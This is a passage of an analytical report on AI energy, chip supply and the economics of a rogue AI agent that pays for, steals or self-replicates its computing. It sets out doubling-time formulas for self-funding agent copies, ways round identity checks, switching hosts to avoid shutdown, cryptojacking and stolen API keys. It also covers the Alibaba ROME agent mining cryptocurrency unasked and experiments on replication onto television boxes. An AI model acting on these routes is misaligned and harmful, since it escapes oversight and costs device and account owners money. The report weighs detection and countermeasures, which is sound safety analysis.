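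Huawei is held back by a shortage of usable high-bandwidth memory, according to another Epoch AI report. Nvidia's supply is 73 times as large in 2026 and should still be 11 times as large in 2028. Nvidia also gets nearly 3 times as much computing from each gigabyte, and this advantage should grow to 9 times by 2028. Multiplying the two gaps for 2028 puts Huawei's output at about 1 percent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's.

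China's case shows that abundant energy is not enough to build frontier AI. But American export controls cause much of China's chip shortage, so other countries won't necessarily run out of chips before power. If the controls ended, China could probably power imported chips faster than the United States could. The Council estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

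### The Gulf war

In April 2026, while war had closed the Strait of Hormuz, Epoch AI examined how a long closure would affect chip factories, data centres and investment. The closure had cut off about 20 percent of the world's liquefied natural gas supply, and gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70 percent. American prices hardly moved because US export terminals were already at capacity, so foreign buyers could not bid for more gas.

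Most AI chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which gets 30 to 40 percent of its electricity from gas. TSMC used about 25 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, which cost roughly $3 billion, less than 3 percent of its revenue. Its operating profit was more than half of revenue, so electricity prices would have to rise about seventeenfold to eliminate that profit. Rationing would be a greater danger, but Epoch AI expected Taiwan to protect its chip factories and cut off other businesses first.

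Epoch AI also expected data centres that were already running to stay open, but higher power prices could raise the total cost of a new European or Asian project by 10 to 20 percent, enough to cancel some of them. Epoch AI suggested that developers might eventually build that capacity in the United States instead. In the Gulf, Iranian attacks disrupted Amazon's data centres, and Iran threatened to destroy a gigawatt site under construction for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates. The largest direct loss might be Gulf investment in AI, worth tens of billions of dollars a year, though the industry's total spending was approaching $1 trillion.

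Others were more worried. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) warned that the war could squeeze the supply of materials chipmakers need, and The Information expected higher oil prices to cause inflation and so raise borrowing costs. The strait stayed closed much longer than the two-week ceasefire agreed in April had suggested. In July, scsp222's technology policy newsletter *Is Iran's Ceasefire Faltering?* put oil traffic through it at effectively zero. Yet chip sales kept growing. The total computing power of the AI chips Broadcom delivered doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which suggests that Epoch AI was right about chip production. It is too early to tell how many European and Asian projects have been cancelled because of the war.

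### Who pays for the build-out

The initial money for the build-out comes from cloud companies. Five of them spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, largely on data centres, and the IEA expects that figure to rise by 75 percent in 2026. Their capital spending exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production. In June, Epoch AI projected that five large companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings.

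The IEA likewise judges that data-centre investment now exceeds what companies can fund from their own balance sheets and will need large sums from capital markets. Lenders and other outside investors therefore bear part of the risk, and the pace of construction depends on the returns they expect. Epoch AI, using Anthropic as a case study, judged in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If lenders became unwilling to fund more data centres, construction would slow, but finished ones would be cheap to keep running, as shale wells were.

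Taxpayers help fund data centres through tax exemptions. Virginia, which has the largest group of data centres in the United States, gave up about $928 million in sales tax on their equipment in the 2023 budget year, according to the state legislature's auditors. The auditors' 2024 study puts the peak capacity of Northern Virginia's data centres at 5 gigawatts and cites a local utility's estimate that they use 60 percent of it on average. The exemption works out to about $35 per megawatt-hour of that electricity, more than the $21 that Australian governments are paying to save the Tomago smelter. But companies receive the exemption for buying servers, so it lowers the cost of chips more than the cost of power.

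The effect on other customers' electricity bills is harder to establish. New demand can raise bills by forcing utilities to build, or lower them by spreading the cost of existing power lines over more sales. The main findings conflict:

- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that US states with faster-growing demand tended to have lower average retail prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025.
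- PJM's independent market monitor found that wholesale prices in its mid-Atlantic and Midwestern region were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres.
- Roytburg reported that data centres had raised a typical Ohio household's electricity bill by at least $15 in summer 2025.

Ostrovsky, who describes the first two findings, adds that some observers instead blame PJM's flawed demand forecasts. Texas also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices, and its prices rose much less. The studies can all be right because they cover different years and regions, and because spare capacity that once kept prices down may be running out. Up to a quarter of a 76 percent increase is as much as 19 percentage points, a large increase for customers who may never use the AI.

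Data centres that burn gas on site can pollute nearby neighbourhoods. In Memphis, xAI powered its first Colossus site with gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls. University of Tennessee researchers, working for TIME in 2025, found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. Many data centres run on grid power and cause no such local pollution. But Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI sites under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, so the pollution could affect many more people if on-site gas power becomes more common.

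Data centres also use water for cooling. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, around 0.1 percent of what the country's public water systems withdraw. Even so, one large site can matter to a dry town. Newer AI data centres circulate liquid through metal plates on the chips, and their water loss depends on whether they then release the heat by evaporation.

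These costs have provoked resistance. Columbia Business School (2026) lists local moratoriums, grid queues and rising household bills among the reasons developers are changing where they build. New York halted new data centres in July 2026, according to scsp222. Lawsuits claim that such moratoriums are unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline listed in the newsletter fasterplease.

### Delays and new locations

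Energy has slowed the build-out. The IEA's projection for 2030 has hardly changed since 2025, even though investment has surged, because shortages of equipment, grid connections and chips have made faster growth less likely. A delay of a few months also matters more in AI than in most industries. If capacity doubles every nine months, a six-month delay leaves developers with 37 percent less capacity on any given date.

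Cancellations traced to energy are harder to find. In December 2025 a prospective tenant ended a $150 million deal to help build Fermi's Texas campus, where the company plans to generate its own power from gas. Latitude Media reports that Fermi's shares fell 34 percent in a day. The cancelled deal shows the risk of building power plants before finding customers rather than a shortage of power. OpenAI's Stargate project had about 0.3 gigawatts running at Abilene in April 2026 and 0.8 by November.

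The clearest effect has been on where data centres are built. Columbia Business School describes a shift to "power first" siting, in which developers look for electricity before anything else. This search has led them to gas fields, former bitcoin mines and the old Hawesville smelter. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Gulf states have been offering energy and capital to attract developers. A ban in New York may send projects to states with weaker rules.

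These obstacles all affect data centres that developers have yet to build or connect. A dangerous model trained at New Carlisle would start with about a gigawatt of power.

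## An AI agent that pays for its own computing

Developers pay for the electricity at sites like New Carlisle. An AI that had escaped its developer, or that somebody had released and then forgotten, would have no such sponsor and would have to earn its keep. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-funding once its expected revenue covers its costs:

expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers and storage + payment fees + failed attempts

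Electricity has no separate term because the agent pays for it through the price of servers and model use. Whether energy limits the spread of such agents depends on how much of that price is electricity and how much the agents can earn.

### Electricity's share of the rent

At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a data-centre chip that draws 1 kilowatt, including cooling, uses 10 cents of electricity an hour. An H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so electricity is about 3 percent of the rent. If each chip needs 1.7 kilowatts, as Epoch AI assumed for Meta's training run, the share is 6 percent. The newer B300 draws about twice as much power as an H100 but rents for $10.85 an hour, so electricity is a smaller share of its rent.

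If the chip's owner passed on the whole of any rise in the price of power, the rent of an H100 would change as follows:

| Power price per kWh | Electricity per hour | Rent per hour | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.10 | $2.95 | 3% |
| $0.20 | $0.20 | $3.05 | 7% |
| $1.00 | $1.00 | $3.85 | 26% |

A tenfold rise in the power price adds 90 cents, or 31 percent, to the cost of an hour of computing. An agent that was only breaking even would have to earn that much more per hour or shut down. Even Germany's price rise between 2020 and 2022 was less than tenfold, and an agent could have rented chips in another country. Chip owners might also absorb part of the increase rather than leave their chips idle.

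Rents have changed by similar amounts for reasons that have little to do with energy. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 because demand for chips surged. Electricity prices would have to rise about 7.5-fold to add the same 65 cents an hour.

### The cost of an agent for a day

An escaped AI would most likely run on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Providers charge for each token that such a model reads or writes. A token is a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word.

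*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 study by Ornn, a company that tracks chip prices, calculates the cost of running two open-weight models on rented chips. A million output tokens cost $0.12 to $0.35 if the chips never sit idle, and $0.29 to $0.98 in Ornn's base case. But both models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and an agent that reads long documents would pay more than these figures.

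Prices for hosted models are a better guide to a newer model. In November 2026, one provider in *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026) charged 27 cents per million tokens read and $1.08 per million written for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a recent Chinese open-weight model. Suppose an agent works around the clock and takes a step every 20 seconds, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 500 each time. In a day it takes 4,320 steps:

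- reading: 86.4 million tokens × $0.27 = $23.33
- writing: 2.16 million tokens × $1.08 = $2.33

The total is about $26 a day, close to the roughly $1 an hour that Qu and colleagues quote for another Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5. The agent's bill could be much lower, because most of it is for rereading the same material, and many providers give large discounts on text they have recently processed. With a 90 percent discount on reading, the agent would cost about $5 a day. Other providers also charge less for the same model.

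To run a large open-weight model by itself, an agent would need at least one server, usually with eight chips, because the parameters don't fit in the memory of a single chip. Eight H100s cost about $566 a day, including $19 for electricity. A single agent would leave most of that capacity idle. If 50 copies shared the server, each would cost about $11 a day and draw an average of 160 watts. A million copies would need 160 megawatts, about a sixth of what the Mozal smelter used.

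### When copies multiply

Breaking even keeps one copy running. To multiply, copies need a surplus with which to start new ones. If each copy saves its surplus until it can pay for another, their number doubles in:

doubling time = cost of starting a copy ÷ (daily revenue − daily running cost)

Copies that pooled their savings could start new ones sooner and would double in about 70 percent of that time.

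Suppose a copy costs $26 a day to run and $300 to start, which covers new accounts, failed sign-ups and a reserve for bad days. If electricity has the same share of hosted prices as of chip rents, a tenfold rise in the power price increases the running cost to about $34:

| Revenue per copy per day | Doubling time with power at $0.10 per kWh | Doubling time with power at $1.00 per kWh |
|---|---|---|
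| $30 | 75 days | never, because each copy loses money |
| $36 | 30 days | 150 days |
| $60 | 9 days | 12 days |

With revenue of $36 a day and the lower power price, one copy could become about a thousand in 300 days. The tenfold rise in the power price would cut the growth rate to a fifth, but so would a 22 percent fall in revenue. At $60 a day, the same rise would have little effect on growth. Energy prices therefore matter mainly to an agent with a thin margin, as they did to owners of older bitcoin machines.

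Shutdowns raise the bar. Qu and colleagues point out that copies persist only if they start new ones faster than other people take them down. In the terms used here, an average copy has to repay its own starting cost before somebody stops it:

daily surplus × average lifetime in days > cost of starting a copy

Copies must last more than 30 days on average with a surplus of $10 a day, but nine days is enough with a surplus of $34 a day.

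The agent's developer might also take part of its surplus. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy keeps a private wallet and sends the developer a share. If the developer took half the surplus, the doubling time would be twice as long. Qu and colleagues think this arrangement is likely to appear early because it gives people a motive to release such agents.

### What AI agents have earned

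In *AI Replication*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) expected money to be a modest obstacle. He listed freelance writing, programming, surveys and affiliate marketing as legal ways for an agent to earn money, and noted that pennies per transaction might be enough for an agent that runs continuously. A single reward for reporting a security flaw can be tens of thousands of dollars. At $26 a day, $20,000 would keep one copy running for about two years. Rohlf thought legal work could pay for an agent's computing but not for training new models, and he considered autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term.

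Tests of AI shopkeepers give some idea of how well agents handle money. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800 in about a month. By December, newer models with better tools were making a profit in most weeks. But when the Wall Street Journal tried a similar system in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock and a PlayStation, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red.

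Agents have done better in simulation. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business. The best model in November 2025 finished with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in February 2026, a gain of $21 per simulated day. It did this partly by promising customers refunds that it never paid, which might lead real customers to complain or go elsewhere.

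Freelance work is closer to what an escaped agent might attempt. Two tests in 2025 measured how well AI could do it, although no money changed hands. In February, OpenAI tested models on programming jobs for which companies had paid freelancers a total of $1 million. The best model completed jobs worth about $400,000. In October, the Remote Labor Index used 240 complete projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, worth about $144,000. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of them, worth $1,720. That is about $7 per attempt, so an agent of this quality would profit only if an attempt cost less than that and clients kept hiring it even though it failed 39 of every 40 projects.

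These results understate what agents can do today, because models now often finish day-long programming jobs. A programmer's fee for one such job would pay for at least a week of the agent's computing, which costs $26 a day.

Few agents are known to have earned real money. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 report of one that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, slightly more than the running cost estimated above, but the figure covers only one week and leaves out expenses. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media, received more. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, and admirers later sent it tokens worth millions of dollars on paper. It was not independent, because its creator managed its wallet, but $50,000 would cover the running cost of a copy for five years. In early 2026 a developer released Automaton,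 software meant to let agents pay for their own computing and copy themselves. In April, Qu and colleagues still found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long.

### Obtaining computing

An agent with money still has to persuade somebody to rent it a computer. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI would need to replicate on its own. The tasks include getting money and computing power, copying a model's parameters out of a protected system, installing them elsewhere and keeping the new copy running. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 when given the hardest versions.

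The models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

Later that year, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported a 60 percent success rate on its self-replication tests, up from 5 percent in 2023. No model had yet tried to replicate spontaneously, and AISI stresses that the gains came in controlled, simplified environments. Models were also getting better at passing identity checks in these tests, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*.

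The report covers models released up to October 2025. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, still names identity verification as a particular obstacle to full replication, but bases this on an earlier study. It also cites experiments in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine, which requires neither money nor an account. The models of late 2026 are much better at long tasks than those AISI tested, so technical skill is probably no longer the main obstacle.

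Identity checks may not remain a barrier for long either, because an agent can avoid many of them. A cryptocurrency wallet needs no name attached, and anyone with its cryptographic key can spend the money in it. Qu and colleagues list services that accept cryptocurrency for model use and cloud servers. Some smaller companies have rented out servers with eight H100s without asking who the customer was. An agent could also pay a person to open accounts for it. Stricter checks would close some of these routes and make the others more expensive, which would raise the starting cost in the growth formula.

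Anonymity can also reduce an agent's income. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines markets in which agents can easily abandon one identity and create another. A bad reputation has little effect there, because an agent that cheats a customer can return under a new name. Customers who understand this have reason to pay only after delivery, offer less or hire somebody they can sue. An AI company operating legally from a registered address would have an advantage over an escaped agent doing equally good work.

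### Competition and scarce chips

The price of the work matters more than any of these costs. While people still do most of a job, their wages set its price. Even at $15 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $120, far above the $26 that the agent needs. But once lawful AI services do the same job, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running a model. A customer can rent the same open-weight model directly instead of paying an anonymous agent.

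There are signs of this squeeze in 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged because of cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, while chip rents rose. Businesses used more AI, but growth in their spending slowed sharply. An agent that rents its own chips would pay more for computing while customers paid less for what it sells. An agent that buys tokens from a provider would at least pay less for them.

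One possible advantage for an open-weight agent is lower cost. Ornn finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. However, closed models are cheaper at some levels of ability, and the best of them outperform every open model. Legal companies can also use the same open models, so this advantage wouldn't last.

Competition also weakens the effect of energy prices. If electricity became more expensive everywhere, an escaped agent's lawful competitors would eventually charge more, so the agent could too. But its competitors don't have to pay to evade identity checks or replace lost accounts. Those costs come out of the agent's surplus, and they are more likely than electricity to make it unprofitable.

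Sometimes there are no chips to rent at any reasonable price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that on-demand H100 chips were sold out from February to April 2026. Customers who already had them were unwilling to give them up. An agent trying to copy itself during those months would have had trouble finding a server, however much money it had earned.

Older chips have also become harder to find. According to Ornn, customers were renting 74 percent of available A100s, which were released in 2020, in March 2026 and 90 percent in September. The shortage may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in November, but the EconoTimes figures for the end of that month show rents still rising for three of four Nvidia chips. Prices also varied by seller in mid-October. EconoTimes' *H100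 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53, and a newcomer without a contract would probably have paid closer to that than to the $2.74 transaction price.

### Agents with no hardware of their own

An agent doesn't need its own copy of the model it runs on. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, turns a hosted language model into an agent that can work for long periods. One OpenClaw agent differs from another in a handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that hold its instructions, personality and notes. A large model's parameters take up roughly a terabyte, about 20 million times as much.

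Such an agent can copy itself by renting an ordinary server, installing OpenClaw, uploading its files and starting the program. The server needs no AI chips because the model runs in somebody else's data centre, whose owner pays for the electricity and recovers the cost through the price of tokens. Renting the server costs a few dollars a month, and some providers offer small ones free. An agent willing to start copies without a reserve might spend only $30 on each one. With a surplus of $10 a day, the number of copies would double every three days instead of every 30.

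These agents are also easier to stop. The company hosting the model receives every request and can close the account, and an agent that depends on one company's closed model can't get it elsewhere. An agent using an open-weight model can switch to another host. Ornn cites listings from September 2026 in which 18 to 22 providers served each of several popular open models, with the most expensive charging 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest. To block the agent, most of these companies would have to cooperate, and they would first have to distinguish it from the many legal agents that send similar requests.

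An agent could escape this oversight by downloading an open-weight model and renting a server. It would then need about $566 a day and a company willing to rent it one.

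## Computing and electricity taken from others

An agent that can't afford $566 a day might take over someone else's server instead of renting one. The owner would then pay for the electricity, so even a tenfold price rise would give the agent no reason to use less. The agent could still lose the server if the owner noticed the bill or fixed the security flaw that let it in. Criminals have stolen computing and electricity for years, mostly to mine cryptocurrency, and those cases show what usually stops such theft.

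### Hijacked computers

Cryptojacking means mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers without permission. Ordinary computers can't compete with the specialised machines that mine bitcoin, so most cryptojackers mine Monero, a currency whose mining formula suits ordinary processors. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, analysed about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and traced the payments to the criminals' wallets. They estimated that criminals had mined about 4.4 percent of the Monero in circulation, worth nearly $58 million.

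Victims usually lose much more than the thief gains. *End-to-End Analysis of In-Browser Cryptojacking* (2018) found that when a website secretly mines cryptocurrency on a visitor's laptop, the visitor's electricity costs about seven times what the site earns. The gap can be wider when thieves use a victim's cloud account, because the victim pays to rent the hardware as well as for the power. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) attributes $8,100 of cryptocurrency to a group called TeamTNT, whose victims were billed more than $430,000.

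Charles Parks, an American who promoted cryptocurrency online, defrauded two cloud companies of more than $3.5 million worth of computing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York (*Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*). He used it to mine about $970,000 worth of cryptocurrency between January and August 2021, according to SecurityWeek.

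| Theft | Thief's earnings | Victims' cost | Cost per dollar earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining in a visitor's browser, one session | $0.0006 | $0.0045 | $7 |
| TeamTNT | $8,100 | $430,000 | $53 |
| Parks | $970,000 | $3.5 million | $3.60 |

The TeamTNT ratio may be too high. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* explains that Sysdig found the money in ten wallets from a single campaign, and the group may have had other wallets. But even the lowest ratio in the table would bankrupt a legal miner, who has to cover costs from revenue. A thief can profit from a hijacked machine as long as it earns anything.

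The income from stolen computing is still limited. TeamTNT used more than 10,000 hijacked machines in that campaign and earned about 80 cents from each. *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018) reports that a service with 11,000 unused web addresses earned $7.69 in three months by mining on its visitors' computers. Returns then fell further, and Coinhive, which supplied the software for most websites that mined this way, closed in March 2019 because a fall in Monero's price and a change to its mining formula made the business unprofitable.

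Changes like that also cut off criminals who failed to update their malware. Most of them depended on mining pools, groups of miners who combine their work and share the rewards. The pools could ban accounts that looked like a network of hijacked machines. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found that only some criminals adapted after a ban or a new formula. On underground forums, users advised each other to use fewer than 2,000 machines to avoid attention.

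Arrests are a weaker limit because they come late, and because police would have nobody to arrest if an AI had no human accomplice. Police arrested Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years after his scheme ended, and a judge later sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

At least one AI agent has already diverted computing to mining cryptocurrency. In a paper from late 2025, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that their agent ROME had used some of its training chips this way without being asked. ROME was already running on those chips, so it did not have to break into anything. A firewall flagged unusual traffic from the researchers' servers, which alerted them to the mining and let them stop it.

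### Stolen electricity

Some miners buy their own machines and steal only the power. In November 2025 Malaysia's energy ministry said the national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) to such miners since 2020. By August 2025 the company had found 13,827 sites, which averages about $80,000 of stolen electricity per site. If the power was worth 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the miners took just under 2 terawatt-hours a year, or about 1 percent of what the Bitcoin network uses.

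A site that steals this much electricity is hard to hide because it draws power day and night, gives off heat, and leaves a gap between the electricity that enters a neighbourhood and the amount that customers pay for. Malaysian inspectors look for such gaps and use drones to find unusually hot buildings. In 2021, police in the state of Sarawak destroyed 1,069 seized machines. But the losses continued for years, so raids evidently did not deter everyone.

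Stealing electricity would be difficult for an AI acting alone, because it would need people to set up the site. It would also save the AI little money, since electricity makes up only about 3 percent of the cost of renting an H100 chip. Stealing computing would save much more.

### Stolen access to AI services

Thieves can also use an AI model without breaking into the computer it runs on. AI services identify customers by a password or secret key, and anyone who obtains one can use the model at the customer's expense. Sysdig's researchers named this LLMjacking in 2024 (LLM stands for large language model) and estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

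Some victims have received bills of that size. In February 2026 a small software company that normally spent $180 a month reported that somebody had used its key to run up $82,314 in charges for Google's Gemini models within 48 hours. That sum would pay to run nearly 1,600 copies of the $26-a-day agent described earlier for two days. If electricity made up 3 percent of the charges, the thief used about $2,500 of electricity that the data centre had already bought.

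The customer or the provider will soon notice a bill 457 times the usual monthly amount and can then cancel the key. A spending cap would stop the theft sooner. Providers have also gone to court. Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen keys to sell access to Microsoft's image generator, and in January 2025 it announced that a court had let it seize the group's website.

A thief with many stolen keys could keep access for longer by using each one sparingly. An escaped AI might do the same, but it would need a steady supply of newly stolen keys, and the companies hosting the models could still look for suspicious requests.

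### A model on fifteen television boxes

Household devices offer much less computing than a cloud account, but their owners rarely check what the devices are doing. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether AI models could run and spread on such devices. They considered smart ovens and unbranded Android boxes that plug into televisions.

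In their first experiment, on hardware, the researchers bought 15 Android boxes for about $55 each and split the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 across them. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model, so each ran a piece of it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about one word every three and a half seconds.

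The researchers also tested whether small models could set themselves up on unfamiliar machines. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at this task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

In the last experiment, a model had to copy an AI system from one device to the next until it had reached all eight. The devices were cloud computers imitating Android boxes, on a network closed off from the internet. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, succeeded in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole process. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

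If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They think small models that actually spread this way may be possible soon after, and they expect the number of copies to double over a period of days.

They also acknowledge large gaps between the test and the real world. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists three:

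- The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so the success rate is an upper bound.
- The model directing the copying ran on a separate server, because it was too large for the devices.
- The forecast for the end of the year is a rough estimate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, thinks these gaps undermine the conclusion. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the researchers had deliberately left access open. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still failed to show what the headline claimed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections.

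Kurtzer is right that the experiment does not show an AI deciding to spread, or breaking into a protected device. But a criminal could give a model the same instruction, and insecure devices are common. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Kimwolf, an ordinary piece of malware, infected more than two million devices, mostly unbranded Android television boxes. The separate server seems the more serious gap, because the only model that could manage the whole process was too large for the devices.

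### Whether anyone would notice the electricity

A cheap Android box usually comes with a power adapter rated at about 10 watts. If it averages 5 watts while running its part of the model, the group of 15 uses 75 watts, and each token takes:

75 watts ÷ 0.39 tokens per second ≈ 190 joules

At that speed, a million tokens would take about 30 days and 53 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $8 at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. If each box were in a different home, each household's monthly bill would rise by about 53 cents, or about $1.07 if the box drew the adapter's full 10 watts. Many boxes are on all the time anyway, so the increase would be smaller still.

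A data centre uses far less energy for each token. The third row of the table converts Ornn's estimates of $0.12 to $0.98 per million tokens into energy, assuming that a chip rents for $2.95 an hour and draws 1 kilowatt. The second row is based on a home experiment described below, with an assumed power of 7 watts.

| Hardware | Tokens per second | Energy per token | Electricity per million tokens at $0.15 per kWh |
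|---|---|---|---|
| 15 television boxes, 26-billion-parameter model | 0.39 | 190 J | $8 |
| One small computer, 1-billion-parameter model | 13 | 0.5 J | 2 cents |
| One data-centre chip, Ornn's open-weight models | 840 to 6,800 | 0.15 to 1.2 J | 1 to 5 cents |

The television boxes therefore use roughly 160 to 1,300 times as much energy per token as the data centre, though the comparison is approximate because the models differ in size and ability. The electricity alone for a million tokens on the boxes would cost over seven times the $1.08 that one provider charged for a million output tokens from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The boxes make sense only for an agent whose electricity is paid for by the boxes' owners, who are unlikely to notice 53 cents.

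### What such a slow copy could do

Speed is a much greater problem for the agent than energy. A group of 15 boxes writes about 34,000 tokens a day, while the hosted agent described earlier writes 2.16 million, or 64 times as many. The boxes would need 21 minutes to write the 500 tokens that the hosted agent writes every 20 seconds, plus time to read whatever the task required.

Boxes in separate homes would be even slower, because each would have to pass its results to the next over the internet. If each transfer took 0.05 seconds, 15 transfers would add 0.75 seconds to each token, and the speed would fall to about 0.3 tokens a second. The group would also stop whenever somebody unplugged one of its boxes, unless it had spares.

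A model small enough for one device avoids these delays. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model generated about 13 tokens a second and passed six of eight checks. It could dim a light when asked, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices.

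Saxton also prepared a version with 4 billion parameters, which might have done better, but it needed about 3.6 gigabytes of memory and the computer had only 3 free. A model with 9 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would need 4.5 gigabytes for its parameters alone, so it would not fit on one of Anthropic's television boxes either. With so little memory, the choice is between a fast model that makes elementary mistakes and a better one that runs extremely slowly.

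This choice will become easier as small models and household hardware improve. A gaming computer with a good graphics card could already run a 26-billion-parameter model at a useful speed. But if it drew 350 watts around the clock, it would add about $38 to the monthly electricity bill and run its fans all night, so its owner would be more likely to notice than the owner of a television box.

### Whether large numbers compensate

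Even a very large network of hijacked devices would have little computing power. Stanciuc reports an estimate from the Anthropic research that a network the size of Kimwolf would have about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips. An agent could rent those chips for about $2,800 a day.

Two million boxes at 5 watts each would draw 10 megawatts, about 250 times as much as the 40 chips. The boxes' owners would together pay about $36,000 a day for electricity, or nearly $13 for each dollar's worth of computing. That ratio is within the range of the cryptojacking cases, but each owner would pay less than 2 cents a day.

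At this rate, 50,000 boxes equal one H100. A billion boxes would match only 20,000 H100s, about a quarter of the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. The boxes would draw 5 gigawatts, which the world's electricity grids could easily supply, so the number of insecure devices would limit the plan well before electricity did.

The network also could not use its computing power as freely as a data centre does. It would need at least 250 boxes to hold a large model's terabyte of parameters, and probably more to leave room for other software. Each token might have to pass through all of them in turn. Adding more groups of boxes would let the network write more texts at once, but it would not make any one group produce text faster. Extra groups therefore help with jobs that divide into many small, independent pieces, such as sending scam messages to different people, but help much less with long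 planning in which each step depends on the one before.

Hijacked devices also help the AI to survive. A few central servers usually control an ordinary network of hijacked devices, and in March 2026 US authorities disrupted Kimwolf and three other networks by seizing such servers. Copies that carried their own model could decide what to do without a central server. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers recommend making devices harder to infect and preparing for replicators that never go away.

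Growing from one copy to two million would take 21 doublings, which is about nine weeks if the number doubles every three days and five months if it doubles every week. Part of the delay comes from how slowly the devices run. If a group of boxes had to write 34,000 tokens to find and set up its successor, the writing alone would take a day. Faster devices or more capable small models would shorten the delay.

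Internet providers could use that time to stop the spread. Copying a model means sending gigabytes between household devices that don't normally contact each other, and Stanciuc notes that providers could detect such transfers and quarantine the customers involved. Security updates would also help, but many cheap boxes never receive any, so much of the response would fall to providers. They would need a reason to spend money on a problem that costs each of their customers a few cents.

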